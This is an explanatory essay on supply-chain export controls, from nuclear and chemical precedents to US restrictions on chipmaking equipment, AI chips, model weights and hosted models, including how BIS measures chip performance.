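# Supply-chain controls on restricted technologies, and how far they can extend to AI

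## What it means to control a technology along its supply chain

A supply-chain control restricts several stages of a product's making, sale and use, not only its final user. Governments have long applied such controls to nuclear materials, explosives, and the chemicals used to make weapons or narcotics. Since 2022 the United States has been building similar controls on the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses.

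A supply-chain control puts duties on people who handle a technology, even when nobody suspects them of misusing it. A hospital pharmacist, for example, has to lock up the morphine and count the ampoules because the drug passes through the pharmacy before anyone can misuse it. This goes further than the simpler approach of refusing certain buyers, in which a government names firms or countries that sellers must stop supplying, and everyone else may buy, lend, repair and resell as before.

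Between 2016 and 2022, US policy toward Chinese technology firms expanded from blacklisting individual companies to restricting their supply chain. Steinfeld describes the sequence in *Chips, China and Choke Points*. In 2016, the Obama administration blacklisted the telecoms firm ZTE for passing goods on to Iran. ZTE came off the list in 2017 after a settlement with the Justice Department, and Huawei was added in 2019. In August 2020, the Commerce Department extended the controls to goods from any country if they contained US technology and were bound for Huawei's products. In October 2022, BIS issued a rule that amounted to an embargo on supplying any Chinese firm with technology for making advanced chips. The rule also barred US persons, including engineers, from supporting work at certain Chinese chip plants.

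### One machine, six stages

An example shows where the duties can fall. Suppose a company makes a printer that uses a laser to build metal parts from powder. Aircraft firms want it for turbine blades, but it makes missile parts equally well, so a government decides to restrict it.

The supply chain starts with materials. The printer runs on a fine alloy powder, and the government can require powder producers to sell only to registered customers, record quantities, and report thefts or unusual orders. Because printing uses up the powder, this control also limits the use of printers that were stolen or otherwise obtained despite every other control.

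Production equipment, the machinery used to make the controlled machine, comes next. If only two firms in the world build the rig that aligns the printer's lasers, a licence requirement on the rig determines who can become a printer maker. A ban on servicing can also gradually idle rigs that customers already have.

The maker may need a permit for the plant. It may also have to put a serial number on each printer, report its production, keep the drawings away from unapproved staff, or build in a lock or a location sensor.

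Makers usually sell to factories through a distributor, which typically must carry out a know-your-customer check to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. The government can also limit sales to authorised dealers and require a signed statement of the intended use.

Once the printer is in its owner's factory, the seller has lost most of its leverage, so controls at this stage are conditions the owner accepted at purchase. The owner must keep the printer at a declared address, ask before moving or reselling it, admit inspectors, and report it if it is lost.

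The remote user sends a design file over the internet, and the factory prints the part, tests it and sends back the measurements. Because the user never handles the printer, a ban on shipping printers to the user's country has no effect on this business. To control it, the government has to require the printer's owner to find out who is behind each job, screen the designs, keep logs and refuse some jobs.

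Controls near the top of the supply chain are easy to police because they bind few firms, but those firms can tell very little about the eventual use. A supplier of metal powder for 3D printing, for example, may not know whether it will go into missile parts or dental implants. A printer owner who reads the design files is far better placed to spot a missile part, but there may be thousands of owners, and some of them will be complicit.

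### The working vocabulary

A control list is an official list that defines restricted items by their technical properties. *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers commodities, software and technology. Its entries can be very specific. For example, some national-security controls apply to shotguns with barrels shorter than 18 inches but not to those with longer barrels. Items that are under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) but not on the list are labelled "EAR99".

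A licence is government permission for a particular transfer or activity. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, its user and its use. For chemicals and equipment that could serve a weapons programme, the review factors in BIS's *Control Policy* include the plausibility of the stated use, whether the user can store the goods securely, and the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user, place or use. Reviewers also consider the export controls of every country the goods will pass through.

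BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines four terms for the movements that can need a licence. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a later shipment from one foreign country to another, so a US-made printer is still subject to BIS's rules when a German dealer sells it on to Brazil. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. If a factory switches its printer from making turbine blades to making missile fins, that counts as a transfer, even though the printer has not moved or changed owner. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, and showing someone the drawings is enough. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

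List-based controls apply to specified items. End-user controls depend on who will receive or use an item, and end-use controls on what it will be used for. These last two are often combined. The part of BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) on end users and end uses, for example, restricts microprocessors for both military uses and military users. An end-user or end-use control that covers unlisted items is called a catch-all control. An ordinary office computer may need no licence for most destinations, but an exporter who knows that it is going to a nuclear-weapons programme has to apply for one. With catch-all controls, the government doesn't have to foresee every useful component, but the controls depend on what exporters know and will admit to knowing.

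The best-known end-user control is the US Entity List. It names people and organisations that the government reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides whom to list. A supplier then needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the items specified in the entry to that entity. BIS can also list an address without naming a firm, for instance when several listed firms share a building or when it does not know the firm's name.

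A restricted firm can evade a list of names by setting up a new company, which costs little. Listing an address is one response to this old problem. In September 2025 BIS tried a broader one, a rule that extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule two months later, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027.

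Country Group D:5 is the equivalent for whole countries. BIS's *Country Groups* uses it for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS takes the membership from the State Department's list, which prevails if the two differ. Macau is not in the group, so US chip rules often refer to "D:5 or Macau".

### Lists that several countries share

One country's control list achieves little if other countries sell the same goods, so exporting states have formed groups to coordinate their lists. Western countries set up the earliest of these, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949 to keep arms, nuclear materials and dual-use technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Members enforced the controls unevenly. In the best-known breach, in the 1980s, the Soviet Union obtained machine tools from Toshiba's machine division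 in Japan and numerical controllers from Kongsberg in Norway, and used them together to cut quieter submarine propellers. After the Cold War, CoCom's 17 members agreed to disband it, and it ceased to exist on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Four groups now do this work. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes them as informal bodies that operate by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology. Since 1985, the Australia Group has covered exports that could help to make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with related dual-use items. In 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement took over conventional arms and dual-use goods from CoCom.

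Wassenaar is a looser body than CoCom was. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, notes that Wassenaar's 42 members do not name a target bloc and cannot veto one another's exports. But any member can block a change to the common list. Russia, a member from the start, has used that power since its invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI reports that Russia blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states, and the EU, responded by adopting their own controls. A newer technology may therefore appear on a dozen national lists without an agreed common text, and the details can differ between lists.

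### The AI chain in the same form

The supply chain of an AI system has five links that matter for control.

| Link | What it is | Counterpart in the printer's chain | What a person with access obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that form circuits on silicon | The laser-alignment rig | The means to make chips |
| Chips | Processors that train and run AI models | The printer | Computing power for as long as the chips last |
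| Data centres | Buildings full of chips, for the owner's use or for rent | The factory that owns the printer | A share of the computing power |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that make a model work | None | A model to run, copy and alter at will |
| Hosted models | Models that run on a provider's computers, for use over a network | The print-by-internet service | The model's output, without the weights |

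The fourth row differs from the others because a data centre is both a chip's final destination and the factory in which a developer makes a new product, the weights, which have their own makers, holders and remote users. For a while, US rules followed this logic. In January 2025 BIS created a control-list category for the weights of certain advanced models. It claimed jurisdiction over weights from foreign data centres by arguing that the data centre was a "plant" and the controlled chips inside it were a major component. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that included this category, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

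The November rule moved the controls toward the remote user. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the original sale, even if whoever holds the chips by then had no part in that sale. BIS (2026) explained that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. The older method of technical thresholds and licences still applies to chips and the equipment that makes them. A US order of June 2026 on two models from the developer Anthropic drew attention to hosted models.

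*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a similar chain and matches its parts to older controls. It proposes tracking AI chips as states track fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons, and having AI companies detect and prevent malicious use as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. For weights it proposes security "similar to controls on other sensitive information", the only part of the chain for which it cites no physical material as a precedent. That seems right, because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, which is not possible with a chip that has to be made in a factory. This part of the paper's argument is mainly about terrorists and small pariah states. The November rule is aimed at companies from China and other embargoed countries, some of which have far more money and engineers than any terrorist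 group, so a control that stops a terrorist group may only delay a large Chinese laboratory.

### Why bind the whole chain

One reason to place duties on the distributor and the eventual owner is that buyers can lie or have someone else buy for them. When the Commerce Department widened the Huawei restrictions in August 2020, then Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to make it harder for Huawei to work through third parties. If the only check is to ask buyers who they are and what they want, a convincing front company may pass. Duties further along the chain create more points at which a false account could be detected.

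The other reason to control upstream suppliers is that there are often few of them. A stage is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that controlling them affects everyone further down the chain. In the printer's case, a government that can bind the two makers of the alignment rig doesn't have to find every would-be printer maker in the world. But any state that hosts a chokepoint can use it. SIPRI describes how China has strengthened its export controls since 2020 and used them to retaliate and coerce, mainly in response to the United States.

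Several imperfect checks along a supply chain can together stop most forbidden transfers. Suppose, in an invented example, that a forbidden transfer has to get past checks by the maker, the distributor and a licensing officer, and that each check catches half of the forbidden transfers that reach it. If the checks are independent, the share that gets through is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, so together they stop seven in eight.

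Now suppose that all three checkers rely on the same signed statement of end use. A forgery that fools the maker also fools the other two, so half of the bad transfers get through. Real cases probably fall in between. If the checkers rely on a shared document in a third of cases and work independently in the rest, one bad transfer in four gets through. A third check is therefore worth much more if it uses different evidence, such as a site visit or a record of who really owns the company.

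Buyers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. A buyer with a one-in-eight chance per attempt who tries five times, under a new name each time, has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (7/8)⁵). This is one reason for checkers to share their refusals with each other, and BIS does count an earlier denial among its review factors. How much a single success matters depends on the item. Someone who wants to train a large model needs thousands of chips and has to get past the checks many times, whereas someone who wants a model's weights needs only one copy.

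All of this assumes that buyers have to go through a controlled supplier. If half of the forbidden buyers can get an equivalent printer from a country without controls, they skip the checks, and the share of forbidden buyers who get a printer rises from one in eight to nine in sixteen. If all of them can, the checks stop nobody, however many there are. Steinfeld fears that this could happen slowly with chips, since US controls give Chinese firms and their government a strong motive to build their own supply. With software, it can happen in a day. Published information and software fall outside the EAR, so one developer who posts a capable model online can supply every buyer the others have refused.

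## Controls on materials, components and production machines: nuclear and chemical precedents

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material for its core, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and highly enriched uranium comes from plants that raise the share of the rare isotope uranium-235. Few plants can produce either of these fissile materials, so governments put most of their controls on the materials, the plants and the machines that go into them. Chemical weapons are harder to control in this way because many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial goods.

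### The two nuclear lists

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, among them the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, publishes the group's rules. According to the group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the members published their first list in 1978 and were then inactive until 1991.

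This "trigger list" covers goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. Selling any of them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it got around the trigger list by buying dual-use items that were not on the list and using them to build items that were. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that part of this secret programme ran close to the open research that IAEA inspectors were checking. In 1992 the suppliers added a second list for dual-use goods, including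 machine tools, industrial furnaces and vibration test systems.

The trigger list is illustrative, which gives officials some room to decide whether an unusual pump counts as "especially designed". The dual-use list is definitive, with narrow, technical entries, because a vague entry for machine tools would cover equipment used in engineering workshops around the world. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) specify how to test a machine tool's accuracy, including keeping the tool and the measuring equipment at the same temperature for 12 hours beforehand. The list covers second-hand machines as well as new ones, but exempts mass-market software and anything in the public domain.

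The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments and no formal secretariat. Members agree on changes to its control lists once a year, and the IAEA publishes them every three years. Each government chooses whether to act on changes when they are agreed or when they are published (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). One change agreed in 2025 adjusted the temperature range for a type of turbine. That pace suits enrichment technology, which changes slowly, but a chip list that lagged by three years could miss a generation of products.

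### What the buyer has to promise

A government that wants trigger-list goods must accept conditions that last long after delivery. Under the 2016 edition of the rules, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the buyer's government must give a formal assurance that it will not use the goods for a nuclear explosive. It must agree with the supplier on physical protection against theft. It must also have an agreement with the IAEA that puts all nuclear material in its peaceful programme under safeguards, including material from other suppliers and any it acquires later. Before 1992, a country without such an agreement could buy a safeguarded reactor while running another that was not inspected.

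If the buyer passes the goods on, the new recipient has to give the same assurances. For the most sensitive items, such as enrichment equipment and weapons-usable material, the original supplier must also consent. The same conditions apply when a country exports other trigger-list items that it produced using an imported plant or imported know-how.

Suppliers of enrichment plants should also seek a binding promise that the buyer will not enrich uranium above 20%. For established enrichment technologies, they should supply the plant on terms that keep the buyer from copying it. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer refuses other checks, the supplier can ask for its goods back, although a government in that position seems unlikely to return a reactor.

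The conditions for dual-use goods are lighter. The end user states what the item is for and where it will be, and promises not to use it, or any replica of it, in a nuclear weapons programme or an unsafeguarded fuel cycle. If the goods are going to a country that does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure the right to approve any retransfer to a third country.

These rules become legally binding only when a member writes them into national law, and each member decides on its own licences. When a member refuses to license a dual-use item, it notifies the others, who agree to consult it before approving the same transfer. The group says that refusals are rare and that nearly all have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Members can also make exceptions. In 2008 they agreed to allow supplies to India's safeguarded civilian plants, although India had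 never accepted safeguards on its whole programme and the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

### Counting the material

Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* divides a country's nuclear industry into "material balance areas", usually one for each facility. The operator measures everything that enters or leaves an area and periodically takes stock of what is inside. The government passes the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them on site. The government must report changes in inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen.

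Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium. It receives a shipment labelled 120 kg from another plant and enters that figure in its books. It then weighs the shipment, finds 119.8 kg and reports a "shipper/receiver difference" of 0.2 kg. Later it sends 100 kg to a customer. The books should show 500 + 120 − 0.2 − 100 = 519.8 kg. If the annual stocktaking finds 519.1 kg, the 0.7 kg difference is "material unaccounted for".

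Since every shipment is recorded in two sets of books, a thief would have to falsify both or hide the loss within the measurement error. The unaccounted amount should be zero for countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, but some discrepancy is normal for powders and liquids and is not in itself evidence of theft. This is a weakness at large plants, because an error of half a percent at a plant that handles ten tonnes of plutonium a year comes to 50 kg, enough for several bombs.

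In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspections can expose a false declaration, as they did in 1992 when inspectors found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. But the accounts of nuclear material cover only what a government declares or inspectors discover, which is how Iraq could run an undeclared programme alongside its declared one.

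Inspectors also need access. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to an IAEA estimate in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. In January 2026 the agency warned that without reports and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, and it repeated the warning in a later report (IAEA, 2026). By June 2026 the agency had been shut out of the damaged sites for almost a year, and its director general told the board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there (IAEA, 2026).

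### Chemicals and their three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons and sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members report production to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can inspect the larger plants.

| | What it covers | Who declares | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
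| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents such as sarin, and their closest precursors, with almost no civilian use | Almost every producer; a country may hold one tonne in total | Only between members, for research, medicine or protection, normally with 30 days' notice; no onward transfer to a third country |
| Schedule 2 | Other toxic chemicals and precursors, with modest civilian use | Plants that make, process or consume more than a set amount, from 1 kg to 1 tonne a year | Only between members, with minor exceptions |
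| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year | To non-members only with an end-use certificate from the recipient's government |

The convention has a good record on declared weapons. In July 2023 the organisation confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared, which together came to some 72,000 tonnes. The convention has been less effective against ordinary chemicals. Syria joined in 2013, and its forces later dropped chlorine on towns. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but chlorine is on none of its schedules because the world uses enormous quantities of it to treat water and make plastics. No supply control therefore kept Syria from obtaining it.

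The Australia Group's precursor list includes some of the chemicals that a weapons programme would buy but that are on none of the three schedules. Other lists cover chemical plant equipment and biological agents. The group formed after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, having bought the ingredients largely from Western firms. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) also tell members not to let a buyer obtain a controlled part by importing the larger machine that contains it, or by importing a whole factory designed to make a listed precursor.

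The group's "no undercut" rule deals with a buyer who is refused in one country and tries another. A member that receives an application "essentially identical" to one that another member has denied must consult that member before granting a licence, but it can still grant the licence afterwards. The rule applies only to the same chemical, or to equipment of similar specifications, for the same consignee. A buyer with a new company name may therefore escape it, unless licensing officers recognise who is behind the company. The rule also lapses when the original denial expires, and it does not apply to refusals under catch-all controls. Its practical value is probably in the information that members exchange, since it leads a government that knows nothing about a buyer to consult one that does.

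Both the convention and the group have wide reach. Only four countries are outside the convention. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) calls the group's lists de facto international standards, although he also notes renewed criticism of the group. Albania and Montenegro do not belong to the group but have declared that they follow its rules, according to *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

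### Two failures

Export licensing failed to stop the sale of propeller-cutting machines to the Soviet Union. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, half owned by Toshiba, shipped eight computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Four of them were large nine-axis models. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. CoCom, the Western export-control group of the time, barred such sales, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler machine.

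A man who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985, after official checks had failed to detect it. The Japanese ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the sale and accepted its denial. The affair became public only in 1987, after American pressure. Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five. In 1988 the US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period.

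How much the Soviet navy gained from the machines is still in dispute. Its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, partly because a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear them. The weakness in the licensing system is clearer. Even a control list that defines a machine tool precisely can fail if the licensing office accepts the seller's description of the machine without checking it.

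The Khan network exploited a different weakness, the lack of serious controls in some countries. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and used them for Pakistan's weapons programme. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship bound for Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts, many of them from a factory in Malaysia. Libya gave up its programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

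Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither did the United Arab Emirates, where the network did much of its trading. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have export controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The same year, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all rule for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. In 2005 the group made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for supplying nuclear goods.

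The controls did not stop Khan, but they had some effect on his customers. Libya had been buying for years and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program. Even with stolen designs, the network had to make thousands of precise parts and ship them by sea, where a navy could find them. A network that sold copies of model weights could send them electronically, with no cargo to intercept.

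### Are AI chips like uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both are difficult to make, and that more fissile material allows a larger explosion just as more computing power allows a more capable model. They say the second relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Their proposed licence would identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Inspectors would also verify the disposal of broken or obsolete chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken and then sell it.

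In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the safety standards of a new international AI agency. The agreement would start with a registry of chips, which he thinks could begin with reports from six companies.

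Belfield's best evidence is the small number of companies in the AI chip supply chain. Many steps have between one and three, based in the United States and a few friendly countries, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. But this compares chips with the nuclear industry's machine tools and furnaces, not with uranium. Factories also produce AI chips in the millions. Belfield replies that this is still a tiny part of the industry, since the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

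Chips would be easier to count than uranium. They come in whole units that can carry serial numbers, so measurement error could not conceal missing chips, and the amount unaccounted for should be zero. Large data centres are also hard to conceal. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest could use five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared ones. It is much harder to detect what a data centre is doing. An inspector with the right instrument can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium, but a chip training a dangerous model looks just like one running a customer-support chatbot.

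The analogy is weakest on civilian demand. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a government can refuse nearly every request for it and harm hardly anyone. AI chips have buyers in almost every industry, which makes them more like the chemicals on Schedule 3, for which the convention requires only declarations and certificates because refusal would be too expensive. Uranium also has natural thresholds, which is why a 20% limit on enrichment makes sense. Belfield's regulatory threshold, 10²⁶ operations of training, is a rough proxy for danger that he expects regulators to raise over time, so that it catches only the few largest models. But because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power each year, a threshold meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from terrorists would have to fall.

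Belfield counts the short life of chips as an advantage for controls. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new chips, so suppliers keep their leverage. This argument is persuasive about a country trying to match the leading American laboratories, but much less so about the terrorists and small pariah states that most worry Hendrycks and colleagues. Someone who wants to build one weapon doesn't need to be at the frontier, and an old chip can still run any model it could run when new.

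Chips can be reused, whereas a bomb destroys its fissile material and a chemical plant uses up its precursors. The owner of a cluster can train several models on the same chips, then sell the chips and keep the models. Even perfect accounts of the chips would therefore reveal little about what their owners had made with them. Nuclear accounting rules address the equivalent problem in reactors by requiring operators to report the plutonium that forms in the fuel as well as the uranium they load. Belfield's proposals for usage reports and notice of large training runs would serve the same purpose for data centres.

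On balance, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is a durable machine that makes the dangerous thing. Unlike centrifuges, however, chips can also be used remotely over a network. Controls on such machines delayed Iraq and Libya, and they might similarly delay a weak buyer of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. The controls may have helped, but treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making the weapons also deserve some of the credit, and we cannot test what would have happened over the last fifty years without the controls.

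Belfield acknowledges that his proposal would reward smuggling and encourage excluded countries to build their own chips or find algorithms that need fewer of them. It could also repeat the NPT's division of the world into countries that are allowed a technology and those that are not. He thinks the main states developing AI should ideally belong to the same body, but he expects an agency of US allies without China.

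The nuclear suppliers had an easier task than the countries now trying to control chips. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the middle of the Cold War, and Russia and China belong to it now, because none of the nuclear powers wanted more countries to have the bomb. China has the same reason as the United States to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, but much less reason to help enforce chip controls aimed at China. In that respect, chip controls resemble CoCom more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

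## Controls on chipmaking equipment and AI chips

The few firms at each stage of the AI chip supply chain are nearly all in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China at most of those stages. It controls chipmaking machines as well as chips, because a ban on chips alone would achieve little if China could buy the machines and make its own chips.

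### Who supplies each stage

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer, other machines add thin films or etch material away, and inspection tools look for flaws. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

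Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength draws coarser lines. A factory can draw finer lines with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, a method called multipatterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses this method to make "7-nanometre" chips for Huawei. TSMC in Taiwan reached that level in 2018. The extra steps take time, and each one adds a risk of spoiling the wafer.

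| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments that restrict sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Netherlands, United States |
| Advanced DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Etching, deposition and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | United States, Japan |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | United States |
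| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | United States |
| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | United States, Taiwan |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (US) | United States |

A factory that owns one of these machines still depends on the machine's maker for spare parts, software and visiting engineers. When the October 2022 rule barred US persons from supporting advanced Chinese plants, American equipment firms pulled staff out of some of those plants within days. A plant can keep running without this help for a while, but its machines drift out of adjustment and it produces fewer working chips.

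Chip design software is a weaker chokepoint, because a Chinese firm can keep using the copies it already has. BIS added software for designing chips with the newest type of transistor to the control list in August 2022. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers to get licences for sales of design software to China more generally, but it dropped this requirement in July as part of a trade truce.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Without it, an AI chip would be idle much of the time. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. When the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Huawei, which designs China's leading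 AI chips, was getting most of its supply from Samsung.

### Three rounds of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to the control list. It also restricted many items bound for a supercomputer in China. Under the rule, chipmaking tools that are useful only for advanced chips need a licence to be sent anywhere in China. Many more tools, which can make both old and new kinds of chip, need a licence only if the factory makes advanced chips or the buyer is on the Entity List.

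The split lets equipment firms keep selling to Chinese plants that make simple chips for cars and washing machines, but it relies on the buyer's account of what the plant does. The restrictions on advanced factories were the strictest part of the 2022 package on paper, but perhaps also the easiest to get around. CSIS quotes analysts at SemiAnalysis who argue that most tools for 7-nanometre production can also plausibly serve a 28-nanometre line, and that equipment firms were therefore selling almost everything they made to China. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had bought American tools through shell companies.

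The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept their full speed but had slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the model's performance surprised investors around the world in January 2025. BIS had already closed the gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). This rule simplified the chip entry, dropped the test of link speed, and extended the controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in other countries, so that a Chinese firm could not have the chips delivered to its office in Vietnam.

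The December 2024 rules extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They bar sales to China of HBM that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its package. Older HBM can still go to China, but the maker must sell it directly to the end user, who cannot put it in AI chips. BIS also restricted machines for making the vertical connections inside HBM stacks, restricted more equipment to make multipatterning harder, and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

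These rules cover equipment made outside the United States through the foreign direct product rule, which extends licence requirements to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. They exempt 33 countries, including Japan and most of the EU. CSIS describes the exemption as a reward for Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar controls, and an incentive for South Korea, which had not. The rules also removed a motive for firms to move production to escape controls. ASML had threatened to leave the Netherlands in early 2024, but American rules would now apply to it wherever it moved.

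### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needs a number that separates AI chips from the processors in ordinary computers. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula multiplies by 2 to count both operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several sizes, the highest score counts.

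Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives a peak of 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. This figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, but it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, which the rule doesn't allow. Without the shortcut, the peak is 1,979 trillion, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same. The rule multiplies by bit length so that a maker can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on larger numbers.

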